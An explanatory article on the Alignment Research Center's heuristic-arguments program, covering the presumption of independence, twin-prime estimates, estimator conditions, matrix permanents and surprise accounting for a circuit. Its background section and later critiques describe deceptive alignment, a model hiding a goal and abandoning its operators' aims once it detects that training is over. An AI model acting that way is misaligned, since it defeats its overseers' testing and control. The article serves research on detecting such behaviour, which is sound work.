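# Heuristic arguments as checkable explanations of neural network behavior

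## Background on heuristic arguments, certificates and hidden goals

A heuristic argument is a way of estimating a quantity by deduction. The person making it treats things as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them, and accepts that a later argument may change the estimate. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers, and physicists about gases. Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same reasoning to neural networks. They hope to explain a network's behavior precisely enough for a program to use the explanation, and then to predict from it how the network would behave in untested situations.

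The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which leads this work, is a non-profit research organization that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Its program on heuristic arguments began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu.

### What testing leaves open

A neural network is a long calculation whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, so developers mostly learn about a trained network by running it and looking at its outputs.

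The simplest such test is sampling, which estimates an average by running the network on randomly drawn inputs. If a network behaves well on all 1,000 sampled inputs, then by the reasoning of Christiano and colleagues, we can conclude at most that its success rate is probably not much below 99.9%. More samples would tighten that figure, but it would still hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, a model that has only handled practice tasks may later receive control of a real bank account, which is unlike anything in a sample of practice tasks.

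Developers can also search for inputs that make a model misbehave. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes a case where the search is hopeless. The model might contain something like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the model misbehaves only when the function's output equals one particular value, finding a bad input is as hard as reversing the function.

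A hidden goal is an aim that a model would act on in some situations but that does not show in its behavior during training and testing. ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model reasons internally about its training objective and stops trying to do what its operators want once it detects signs that training is over. A model that schemes in this way could have the same test record as one that does not. The two models would differ in their weights, so ARC proposes to look there.

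### Proofs as certificates

A certificate is a text attached to a claim that lets a checker verify the claim with far less work than establishing it unaided. For example, showing by hand that 8,051 is not prime means trying one divisor after another, but anyone given the note "83 × 97" can confirm it with a single multiplication.

A formal proof is a certificate too. Its verifier is a program V that takes a statement φ and a supposed proof π and returns "true", "false" or a question mark, which means only that π neither proves nor disproves φ. The difficulty lies in finding π, since checking it is mechanical: V confirms that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule.

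A proof that a network never produces a certain output would be ideal because it would cover every possible input, not just the tested ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons to doubt that anyone will manage this for large networks. First, a proof has to allow for every way the parts of the network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior in question, and assume the worst about each. Second, it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect one in ten of pi's decimal digits to be zero because they have no reason to expect otherwise, but nobody has proved it. ARC instead proposes assuming a lack of structure by default and correcting that assumption wherever someone finds structure.

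### The presumption of independence and the twin primes

The presumption of independence is a default rule for estimating the average of XY. Without information about how X and Y are related, one estimates it as the average of X times the average of Y. For two events, this means estimating the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities.

Christiano and colleagues introduce the rule with the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians strongly believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, but *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) lists the question as unsolved. The rule can be used to estimate how many pairs there are below one million.

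By the prime number theorem, about 1/ln x of the numbers near x are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is roughly one number in 14. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Using the value at x = one million for every number gives about 5,239 pairs below one million. This estimate is a little crude because primes are denser among smaller numbers. Adding up 1/(ln x)² across the whole range gives about 6,247.

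OEIS's *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* lists the actual count as 8,169, so even the better estimate is 24% too low. The two events are related after all, through divisibility.

Take the prime 2 first. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the correct probability is 1/2 and the estimate should double. Now take 3. Two unrelated numbers both escape being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 to escape together, x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, since a remainder of 0 makes x a multiple and a remainder of 1 makes x + 2 a multiple. That happens one time in three, and 1/3 divided by 4/9 is 3/4. The same reasoning gives every prime p above 2 the correction factor

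(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which gets closer and closer to 1 as p grows. Casselman, in *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, gives the product of all the factors, including the 2 for the prime 2, as about 1.3203. The estimate moves as follows when the corrections come in one at a time.

| Relation taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
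| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |
| Actual count | | 8,169 |

The final estimate is 1% too high. The formula is more accurate for larger numbers. In The Prime Pages' *Twin Primes*, its estimate for the number of pairs below ten billion differs from the actual count of 27,412,679 by about one part in 22,000.

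Someone who stopped after the prime 2 would have made a true and relevant observation, but their estimate would have gone from 24% too low to 53% too high. Christiano and colleagues expect that with any method of this kind, valid arguments will sometimes push an estimate the wrong way by bad luck, and a person who picks arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

### How a heuristic argument differs from a proof and from sampling

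The twin prime estimate is uncertain in two ways. The first is chance. The uncorrected rule predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The second is that someone may notice a relation that everybody had missed, and the probabilities in the argument don't account for this possibility. Christiano and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be, using pairs of primes that differ by one. The uncorrected rule predicts as many of these as twin primes, and therefore infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

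Sometimes the missing relation is much harder to spot. The same rule predicts with probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none, an outcome with a probability of about 5% under the rule. The missing relation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so without small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The authors consider such a drastic reversal unusual. The rule also correctly predicted sparse solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, and in 1988 Euler's 1769 conjecture that none existed was disproved.

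A heuristic argument is revisable because it gives the best estimate based on the relations found so far, and a newly found relation can change that estimate. A correct proof, by contrast, settles its statement for good. In a neural network, a hidden goal could be a relation that nobody has found yet.

Sampling can estimate a circuit's average output but can't explain it. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this is better evidence about its average output than any heuristic argument, because it doesn't depend on noticing every relevant relation. But the samples don't show why the circuit outputs 1, since they would be the same if someone had scrambled its inner workings without changing its outputs. Sampling also fails on very rare events. The hash function SHA-256 has a 256-bit output. If one treats those bits as independent fair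 coin flips, a few lines of deduction show that a random input produces 256 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Distinguishing that probability from an even smaller one, such as 2⁻⁵¹², by sampling would take around 2²⁵⁶ runs, which no computer will ever perform.

### From arguments to a program

Everything so far relied on human judgment about which relations count. Christiano and colleagues want a program to make that judgment, and they define it by analogy with a proof verifier. The program, called a heuristic estimator and written G, takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. The quantity could be the number of twin primes below one million, or the average output of a network over random inputs. Each argument is a formal text π that describes some structure. An argument about a network or circuit is usually called an explanation,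 and ARC also calls it advice.

Without a decisive argument, the verifier V returns a question mark, whereas G always returns a number. In the twin prime example, G would return 6,247 if it had received no arguments. G also has to accept several arguments together, because any one of them may need correcting in light of another, while V needs only a single proof. The authors list formal properties that a reasonable G should have, but in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had them all.

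One of their examples applies the idea to a small circuit instead of to numbers. The circuit has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its last gate outputs 1 when two intermediate values differ. If one treats the inputs to every gate as independent, the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is 30/64, or about 47%. The true chance is 25%. A useful explanation of the circuit would include the reason, which is that the two intermediate values depend on a common input and so tend to agree.

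It is unclear how well this carries over to trained networks. The presumption of independence has a good record in number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 unsolved problems and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn that their own views may have biased the figure because they had no formal standard. Number theorists know from experience which relations among primes matter, but nobody has a comparable list for networks. One critic, commenting under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, asked which independence assumption would explain the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image classifier, and said that no one had offered even a guess.

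### Three meanings of "checkable"

ARC wants explanations that a program can check, and the word "check" covers three separate questions.

A checker can test whether an explanation describes the network accurately. For example, if the explanation includes the claim that two intermediate values depend on the same input, the checker can confirm this from the network's wiring, much as a verifier confirms a line of a proof.

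One can check the accuracy of an estimate drawn from an explanation by comparing it with an exact count, or with samples when an exact count would take too long. If an output is too rare to appear in any sample, there is nothing to compare with, and confidence has to come from how accurate the method was in other cases. An accurate estimate is also poor evidence for the explanation behind it. Someone who multiplied 6,247 by 1.3 for no reason would get 8,121 twin primes, which is closer to the actual count than 8,248.

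An explanation can be true and give an accurate estimate but still leave out something important. Christiano and colleagues describe 15 balls on a frictionless pool table that all start in the left half and roll off in random directions. If one treats the balls as independent, each is almost equally likely to be in either half after 20 seconds, which is very nearly correct. But this argument omits the rare starts in which every ball travels almost parallel to the dividing line and the balls never collide or leave the left half. After a long enough time, such starts account for most of the small remaining bias to the left.

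A hidden goal would be an omission of this kind, because it would rarely affect the model's behavior and would not show up in the average. In a discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one commenter doubts that any search for explanations would find it. The commenter argues that scheming makes no difference to a model's measured performance, and sees no way to make the search reliably cover scheming while ignoring countless other details that also make no difference. ARC does not expect to prove that an explanation is complete. It hopes instead to search for structure so thoroughly that the conclusion becomes robust. This relies on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that a sufficiently unlikely mathematical fact has a structural reason. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names the question of whether good enough explanations can be found at all as the natural candidate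 for the plan's main technical risk.

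## Products and matrix permanents as tests of a checker for heuristic arguments

A heuristic estimator G has to turn a set of arguments into a number, and mathematicians have no agreed rules for doing this. ARC has tried to write such rules down and test them on problems that are easy to state.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a small sum to show what G should do. The sum adds up the sixth digit after the decimal point of the square root of each integer from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, one would expect each digit to be 4.5 on average, so G should start at 20 × 4.5 = 90.

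The first argument is a short proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, so its sixth digit is 5. G should now return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument shows that the sixth digit of √102 is 4, and the estimate goes back to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. After all twenty arguments, G reaches the exact answer, 78. G doesn't search for arguments, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on the ones it receives.

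### Six conditions for an estimator

It is obvious how to combine the arguments about digits, because each concerns a different digit. It is much less clear what G should do when arguments overlap or conflict. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions that a reasonable G should meet. In the table, Π is a set of arguments and G(X ∣ Π) is the estimate of X given those arguments.

| Condition | Formula | Example |
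|---|---|---|
| Constants | G(c ∣ Π) = c | The estimate of the number 7 is 7, whatever the arguments |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY ∣ Π) = a·G(X ∣ Π) + b·G(Y ∣ Π) | If two digits each have the estimate 4.5, twice the first plus the second has the estimate 13.5 |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0 there is an argument π* such that G(X ∣ Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π* | Given a proof that squares are never negative, G never returns a negative estimate for a square |
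| Irrelevant arguments | G(X ∣ Π, π*) = G(X ∣ Π) if π* has no bearing on X | Calculating the digit of √101 leaves the estimate for √102 at 4.5 |
| Repetition and order | G(X ∣ Π) depends only on which arguments Π contains | Submitting the proof about √101 twice still gives 90.5 |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY ∣ Π) = G(X ∣ Π) · G(Y ∣ Π) if Π gives no reason to relate X and Y | The estimate for the product of two unknown digits is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 |

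Two of these are informal, because the paper doesn't define when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related.

The conditions rule out some simple estimators, such as a G that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose that A and B each equal 0 or 1, but have such complicated definitions that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1 and, by linearity, their estimates must too. The midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, which gives a total of 2, while the presumption of independence estimates each as 1/4, which gives the required total of 1.

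It is difficult to meet all six conditions at once, partly because the presumption of independence can contradict a proof. Suppose that X, Y and Z each average 0 and that their squares average 1. Some arguments show that XY and YZ both average 0.9, so X tends to move with Y, and Y with Z. No argument mentions X and Z together, so by default XZ averages 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

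1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

although a square can't be negative. G could simply raise the answer to 0, but this would throw away what the arguments had shown and would break linearity. A better default here is that XZ averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the total 0.42. The authors don't know how to make a similar repair efficiently when the missing information concerns products of many variables. Their own best method, cumulant propagation, meets the other five conditions but fails to respect proofs for this reason.

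Christiano and colleagues report a different failure in an algorithm by their co-author Eric Neyman. The algorithm, which estimates how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1, satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but its estimates change when it receives uninformative arguments.

### Valid and spurious arguments

Even an estimator that met all six conditions might not be reasonable, so the main open problem in 2022 was the broader one of finding an estimator that accepts intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones.

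The twin prime estimate treats the primes as a random set and then corrects for divisibility. To automate this reasoning, G could let an argument prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that arguments could then lead G to any conclusion. Human mathematicians avoid this because they can tell which properties are sensible to use, but nobody has written down how they do it.

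Without a definition of a spurious argument, the authors start from estimates that experts would be very surprised to see overturned. Each test case consists of a quantity X, an accepted estimate μ and the informal argument behind it. G passes if someone can write a formal version π of that argument such that

G(X ∣ Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

Once G has received π, no further arguments should move its estimate far from μ, even if an opponent chose them. How large a change is acceptable depends on the case. For example, the estimated chance that SHA-256 outputs only zeros is 2⁻²⁵⁶. Arguments that change this estimate by a similar amount are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis.

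A program could pass any fixed list of cases by storing the answers, so the authors want to test candidates on cases that their designers haven't seen. In 2022, they believed that every existing fully precise estimator would accept spurious arguments.

### True arguments that mislead

Correcting for divisibility by 2 made the twin prime estimate worse, and a correction can also worsen the estimate of a much simpler sum. Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, so G first estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2.

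Someone who selects arguments on purpose can do more damage than bad luck. Of the twenty square-root digits, nine are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Submitting only the proofs for those nine moves the estimate from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Submitting only the other eleven proofs moves it from 90 to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Every proof is correct, but both estimates are further from the true value of 78 than the initial guess of 90 was. An explanation of a neural network that described only its harmless parts would be selective in the same way.

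A debate between one side arguing for a high value and another arguing for a low one does not reliably solve this, because one side can have stronger arguments by chance. Suppose that a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1. The total is 0, and G's default estimate for each term is also 0. The debaters take turns revealing one term each, with the high side choosing +2 terms and the low side choosing −1 terms. After 100 turns each, the estimate has risen to 200 − 100 = 100.

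In this finite case, the estimate returns to 0 once the remaining terms are revealed. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum for which the estimate instead grows without limit, even though the true value is finite. In another of their examples, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can still move the estimate back and forth between those extremes forever.

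They conclude that G's answer is a reasonable belief as long as nobody cherry-picked the arguments. Otherwise one has to ask how someone chose them, which G cannot do because its only input is the arguments. They think failures to converge occur only for badly behaved quantities such as their infinite sums. If arbitrary quantities had the same problem, they write, their goal would be impossible and the whole project would be in question.

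In 2024 the problem was still open. Christiano and colleagues ask what G should return if an argument calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. G could add up the terms it is given, or it could be required to detect that they were selected. They suggest penalizing each argument for the calculations it contains. This would help a search find better arguments, but G could still be wrong if it were given bad ones.

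### The principle of unpredictable errors

The 2024 paper is mainly about a different condition, the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The principle comes from probability theory, where an ideal reasoner can't foresee in which direction new evidence will move their estimate, because if they could, they would already have changed it.

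The simplest way to formalize the principle is iterated estimation. Let Π′ be a smaller set of arguments and Π a larger set that includes it. The condition is

G(G(Y ∣ Π) ∣ Π′) = G(Y ∣ Π′).

The outer G predicts what the inner G would return with more arguments, and this prediction should equal the current estimate. In the digit example, an estimator that has received only the proof about √101 should predict that its next estimate will be 90.5. The next estimate turns out to be 90, but the first proof gives no reason to expect a fall.

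A second condition, error orthogonality, also covers predictions made from other estimates:

G((Y − G(Y ∣ Π)) × G(X ∣ Π₁) ∣ Π₂) = 0, where Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition requires this error to be unrelated to any other estimate G could have made from the same arguments. To see why Π has to contain Π₁, let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose G uses the proof about √101 to estimate X but ignores it when estimating the total Y. The estimate of Y stays at 90, which tends to be too low when X is high and too high when X is low, so the left side of the equation is 8.25, the variance of a random digit, instead of 0.

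Both conditions require G to estimate its own output. A program could therefore pass by detecting expressions of the form G(G(Y ∣ Π) ∣ Π′) and returning G(Y ∣ Π′) as a special case, without making its other estimates any more sensible. The self-reference also makes the conditions of little use in designing G. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains G's own code, so they don't determine what G should return for any simple quantity.

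The authors therefore try replacing the outer G with an ordinary average. They choose a population D of similar expressions and require the errors over that population to show no pattern. An estimator f is X-accurate if

the average over D of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0

where X is something that one can calculate easily from the expression. If X = 1, this means that f is right on average. If X is the estimate f(Y) itself, the condition is called self-accuracy, and it means that high estimates are not systematically too high or too low.

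For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has error 2c₁, which averages 0 and is independent of 3c₂, so the estimator is right on average and self-accurate. But it is not c₁-accurate, because its error times c₁ averages 2 rather than 0.

An estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X would not reduce its average squared error. This suggests that G could merge several arguments by calculating a separate estimate from each, then using linear regression to find the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error. The merged estimate is accurate with respect to every estimate in the sum. The authors tried this on two problems to see whether G could find the weights efficiently and whether the merged estimates made sense.

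### The expected product of normal variables

The first problem is to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. Variables are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The authors chose this problem because products are the hard part of estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. Additions are easy to handle because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

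A theorem that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. One splits the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results for every possible way of pairing. (For variables with mean 0, the covariance of two variables is the average of their product.) For four variables the answer is

Cov(1,2)·Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)·Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)·Cov(2,3).

Four variables have three pairings, but twenty variables have 654,729,075, so adding up every term soon becomes impossible.

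In this problem, an argument calculates part of the sum. Some arguments cover many pairings with little computation. For example, an argument can pair the first four variables only among themselves, then the next four, and so on. With twenty variables, this covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings but only requires multiplying five three-term sums.

Two arguments may cover some of the same pairings, so G can't just add their results. Christiano and colleagues consider a population in which every covariance is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance 1. The regression weights then depend only on how many pairings each argument covers and how many they share. If two arguments cover 100 pairings each, each gets a weight of 1 if they share none, 2/3 if they share 50, and 1/2 if they share all 100.

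But the authors prove that calculating the overlap is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists don't expect such problems to have a fast method. The proof turns a logical formula into two arguments. The pairings in the first represent the ways of setting the formula's variables to true or false, and those in the second represent the ways of satisfying its clauses. The shared pairings are the formula's solutions, so counting the overlap would count the solutions.

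G could instead estimate the overlap by drawing random pairings from one argument and checking how many also belong to the other. The authors show that the estimates are approximately accurate, but the running time can be exponential when the arguments are nearly identical. A variant of regression that discourages large weights should avoid the slowdown, although they expect that its estimates won't always be self-accurate.

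The hardness result covers only exact merging by weighted sums, so it doesn't prove that accuracy is out of reach. The authors conjecture that no other efficient method gives an exactly accurate merge, and they leave the approximate case open. Still, it is discouraging that G already has trouble combining two simple arguments about one of the simplest hard problems.

### The permanent of a matrix

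In the second problem, G can find the regression weights, but the merged estimate is unreasonable. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all possible products that take one entry from every row, with no two from the same column. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Computing the permanent is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1.

The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates of a matrix's permanent. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has permanent 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8.

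The row estimate treats the choices from different rows as independent, ignoring the rule that the entries must come from different columns. The rows average 3 and 1.5, so a random choice from each has an average product of 4.5, and the two valid choices give 2 × 4.5 = 9. The column estimate does the same with the columns and also gives 9. The matrix estimate ignores both the row rule and the column rule and picks two entries from anywhere in the grid. The average entry is 2.25, so it gives 2 × 2.25² = 10.125. For a grid with n rows, the row estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums.

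The population again consists of matrices whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For two-by-two matrices, the regression formula simplifies to row + column − matrix + 1/2.

They also describe a merge that can be derived by making corrections one at a time, much as in the twin prime example. It starts from the matrix estimate, 10.125. Requiring the entries to come from different rows multiplies this by 8/9, which gives the row estimate, 9. Requiring different columns multiplies it by 8/9 again, which gives 8. In general, this merge equals row × column / matrix. The next table compares the two methods on three grids.

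| Rows of the grid | True permanent | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression merge | Row × column / matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), (2, 1) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10.125 | 8.375 | 8 |
| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the second grid, the regression merge gives a negative estimate. A one-line proof shows that a grid without negative entries can't have a negative permanent, since each product in the sum is at least 0. So there should be an argument that stops G from returning −1.5. The authors know of no natural way to add this argument and keep the estimator accurate. G could return one fixed number for every grid without negative entries, but it would then ignore the three estimates for those grids.

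The other merge is never negative on grids like these. But Christiano and colleagues found that it is neither right on average nor self-accurate over grids of zeros and ones, and they know of no natural population where it is right on average. It is also undefined when the matrix estimate is 0 and the other two are not. The merge conflicts with accuracy because accuracy concerns what one could gain by adding something to an estimate, whereas the merge multiplies corrections.

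The authors consider the multiplicative merge more reasonable, and they treat its failure to satisfy accuracy as a reason to doubt accuracy as a criterion. Their preference is a judgment about what a good estimate looks like, since either method can give the closer estimate. On the third grid, the regression merge is exactly right and the multiplicative merge gives half the true value.

They think the greatest weakness of accuracy may be that it depends on a choice of population, which seems arbitrary. The regression formula above assumes that entries are as likely to be negative as positive, and different assumptions would give different weights. G is supposed to estimate a particular quantity from the arguments about it, without anyone having to choose a population.

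### What remains unformalized

For these reasons the authors rejected accuracy as a substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still believed that a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but had no version they were satisfied with. Under another candidate, "pulling out known factors", G should treat an estimate it can already calculate as a constant when it appears inside a product. This again requires G to reason about its own output.

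Linearity and respect for proofs are precise enough to use, but Neyman's algorithm satisfies both and still behaves badly. The authors find it plausible that one more formal property would rule out the unreasonable estimators. Without such a property, researchers can't ask in precise mathematical terms whether a suitable G exists, and have to judge each candidate by intuition.

The 2024 paper outlines another approach for neural networks, in which a heuristic argument is a model of how the network's internal values are distributed. Work on permanents in 2025 set the more measurable goal of doing as well as sampling.

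### Whether logic and statistics can be combined

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob doubted that a formalism of this kind could exist. After about three months on a work trial at ARC, he concluded that its researchers were confusing a modest claim with an ambitious one. The modest claim is that simple independence assumptions often work well, both in number theory and in statistical models. The ambitious claim is that one formal language could contain both these assumptions and logical proof. He thought the first claim did not support the second.

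Divisibility is a simple example of his point. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so if the two properties were independent, 1/24 would be divisible by both. The true share is 1/12, because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Among even numbers, the properties are independent: half are divisible by 4, a third by 6, and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 by both. But proving this independence requires showing that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are exactly the multiples of 12, which already answers the original question, so the statistical reasoning helps to guess the answer but contributes nothing to the proof.

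Vaintrob later withdrew his blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had underestimated the no-coincidence principle. A circuit could have a very unlikely property, such as always outputting 0, for different kinds of reasons. It might output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to a theorem and there are none, and then the explanation has to include a proof of the theorem. Another part of the same circuit might scramble its input like a hash function, and then the explanation of why that part almost never produces a certain value has to be statistical. A full account of such circuits would need both proof and statistical reasoning.

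He kept several of his criticisms. He still considers the twin primes a largely misleading introduction to the program. He expects any sufficiently general version of the no-coincidence principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior behind a secret key. Because cryptography can hide reasons this way, he also doubts that heuristic arguments will be much use against deception that relies on it. He had sketched a proof that, under some assumptions, any combination of logic and heuristic arguments amounts to ordinary logic with extra axioms. He no longer thinks this makes the project pointless, since mathematicians have developed useful methods for other subjects that are formally equivalent to logic.

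The permanent is a small example of how much work remains. G can be given three statistical estimates and a one-line proof that the permanent isn't negative, but the authors found no satisfactory general rule for combining them. Vaintrob would prefer ARC to spend less time on universal questions about logic and cryptography, and more on what statistical reasoning and proof can together reveal about particular systems.

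## A Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE, and how to score its explanations in bits

In 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC published an easier example than the permanent, a small circuit whose behavior has a complete explanation. He used it to illustrate surprise accounting, ARC's proposed method for measuring the quality of an explanation.

The method measures surprise in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score of an explanation is

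total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

and lower is better. The first part covers the facts about the circuit that have to hold for the explanation to fit, and a fact costs more the less likely it was. Facts that follow from earlier ones are free. The second part measures how unlikely the behavior still is for someone who knows those facts.

### Four explanations of one circuit

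The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. In the top half of the circuit, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine the results, and a seventh combines the outputs of those two. The bottom half has the same shape and receives the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though its mixture of AND, OR and NOT gates looks random.

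**No explanation.** Without any explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

Checking every input would prove the result but would not lower the score, because the 256 bits would move from the second part of Hilton's sum to the first. Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2022 that an exhaustive proof is a valid but bad explanation. It replaces one mystery with many, because each step of the proof seems to work out by coincidence.

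**The final OR gate.** The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so noticing that it is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total is

1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107.25 bits.

This is a large improvement but not a proof, since the output would be FALSE if both halves were FALSE at once.

**The pattern of NOT gates.** Each connection into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two inputs of the final gate form one more pair. That makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the circuit's inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both connections have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a one-half chance of being true, so specifying them all takes 15 bits.

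The pattern creates a negative correlation between the halves. A correlation of −1 means that two values are always opposite, and 0 means that they show no tendency to agree or differ. Suppose that a gate in the first level of the top half receives a and b. Its counterpart then receives NOT a and NOT b, so the correlation at this point is −1. What happens next depends on the two gates:

- If one is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite. For example, "a AND b" is TRUE exactly when "NOT a OR NOT b" is FALSE.
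- If both are ANDs or both are ORs, their outputs agree when a and b differ, and disagree when a and b are equal. They therefore agree half the time, and averaged over the two cases the correlation is 0.

This explanation doesn't include which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, so the two cases are equally likely and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two levels, to −0.25 and then −0.125. Two unrelated values would both be FALSE a quarter of the time. With a correlation of −0.125, this falls to 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.21875, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The total is

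1 + 15 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

The 15 extra bits have saved only slightly more than 15.

**The pattern of AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This covers seven pairs and costs 7 bits. Corresponding gates are now always of different kinds, so the correlation stays at −1 all the way to the final gate. One half is always TRUE, and the final OR gate therefore always outputs TRUE. Nothing surprising is left, and the total is

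1 + 15 + 7 + 0 = 23 bits.

This last explanation is also a proof. Anyone can confirm its 23 facts by looking at the circuit. Together they imply that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, because De Morgan's laws turn the negation of an AND into an OR of negations. Unlike the two previous explanations, this one doesn't assume that the remaining gates are random. Hilton doesn't expect the best explanation always to be a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, for example, the best available explanation would probably treat its output as random.

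### Whether a better explanation exists

Because a low score doesn't show that an explanation is the best one, Hilton compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, also in bits. For instance, choosing one circuit out of 1,000 random ones takes about 10 bits of optimization. If the best known explanation of the chosen circuit's behavior still had a total surprise of 100 bits, the circuit would probably have some structure that nobody had noticed. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

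Hilton could apply the test because he had built the circuit himself. He chose the gates of the top half at random, copied and negated that half using De Morgan's laws, and joined the halves with an OR gate. A circuit of this shape has 15 AND or OR gates and 30 places where a NOT gate can appear, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible circuits. His recipe can produce 2²¹ of them, or one in 2²⁴, so it applies 24 bits of optimization. The explanation fits one circuit in 2²³. The one-bit difference arises because the recipe puts no NOT gates just before the final gate, although two there would work equally well.

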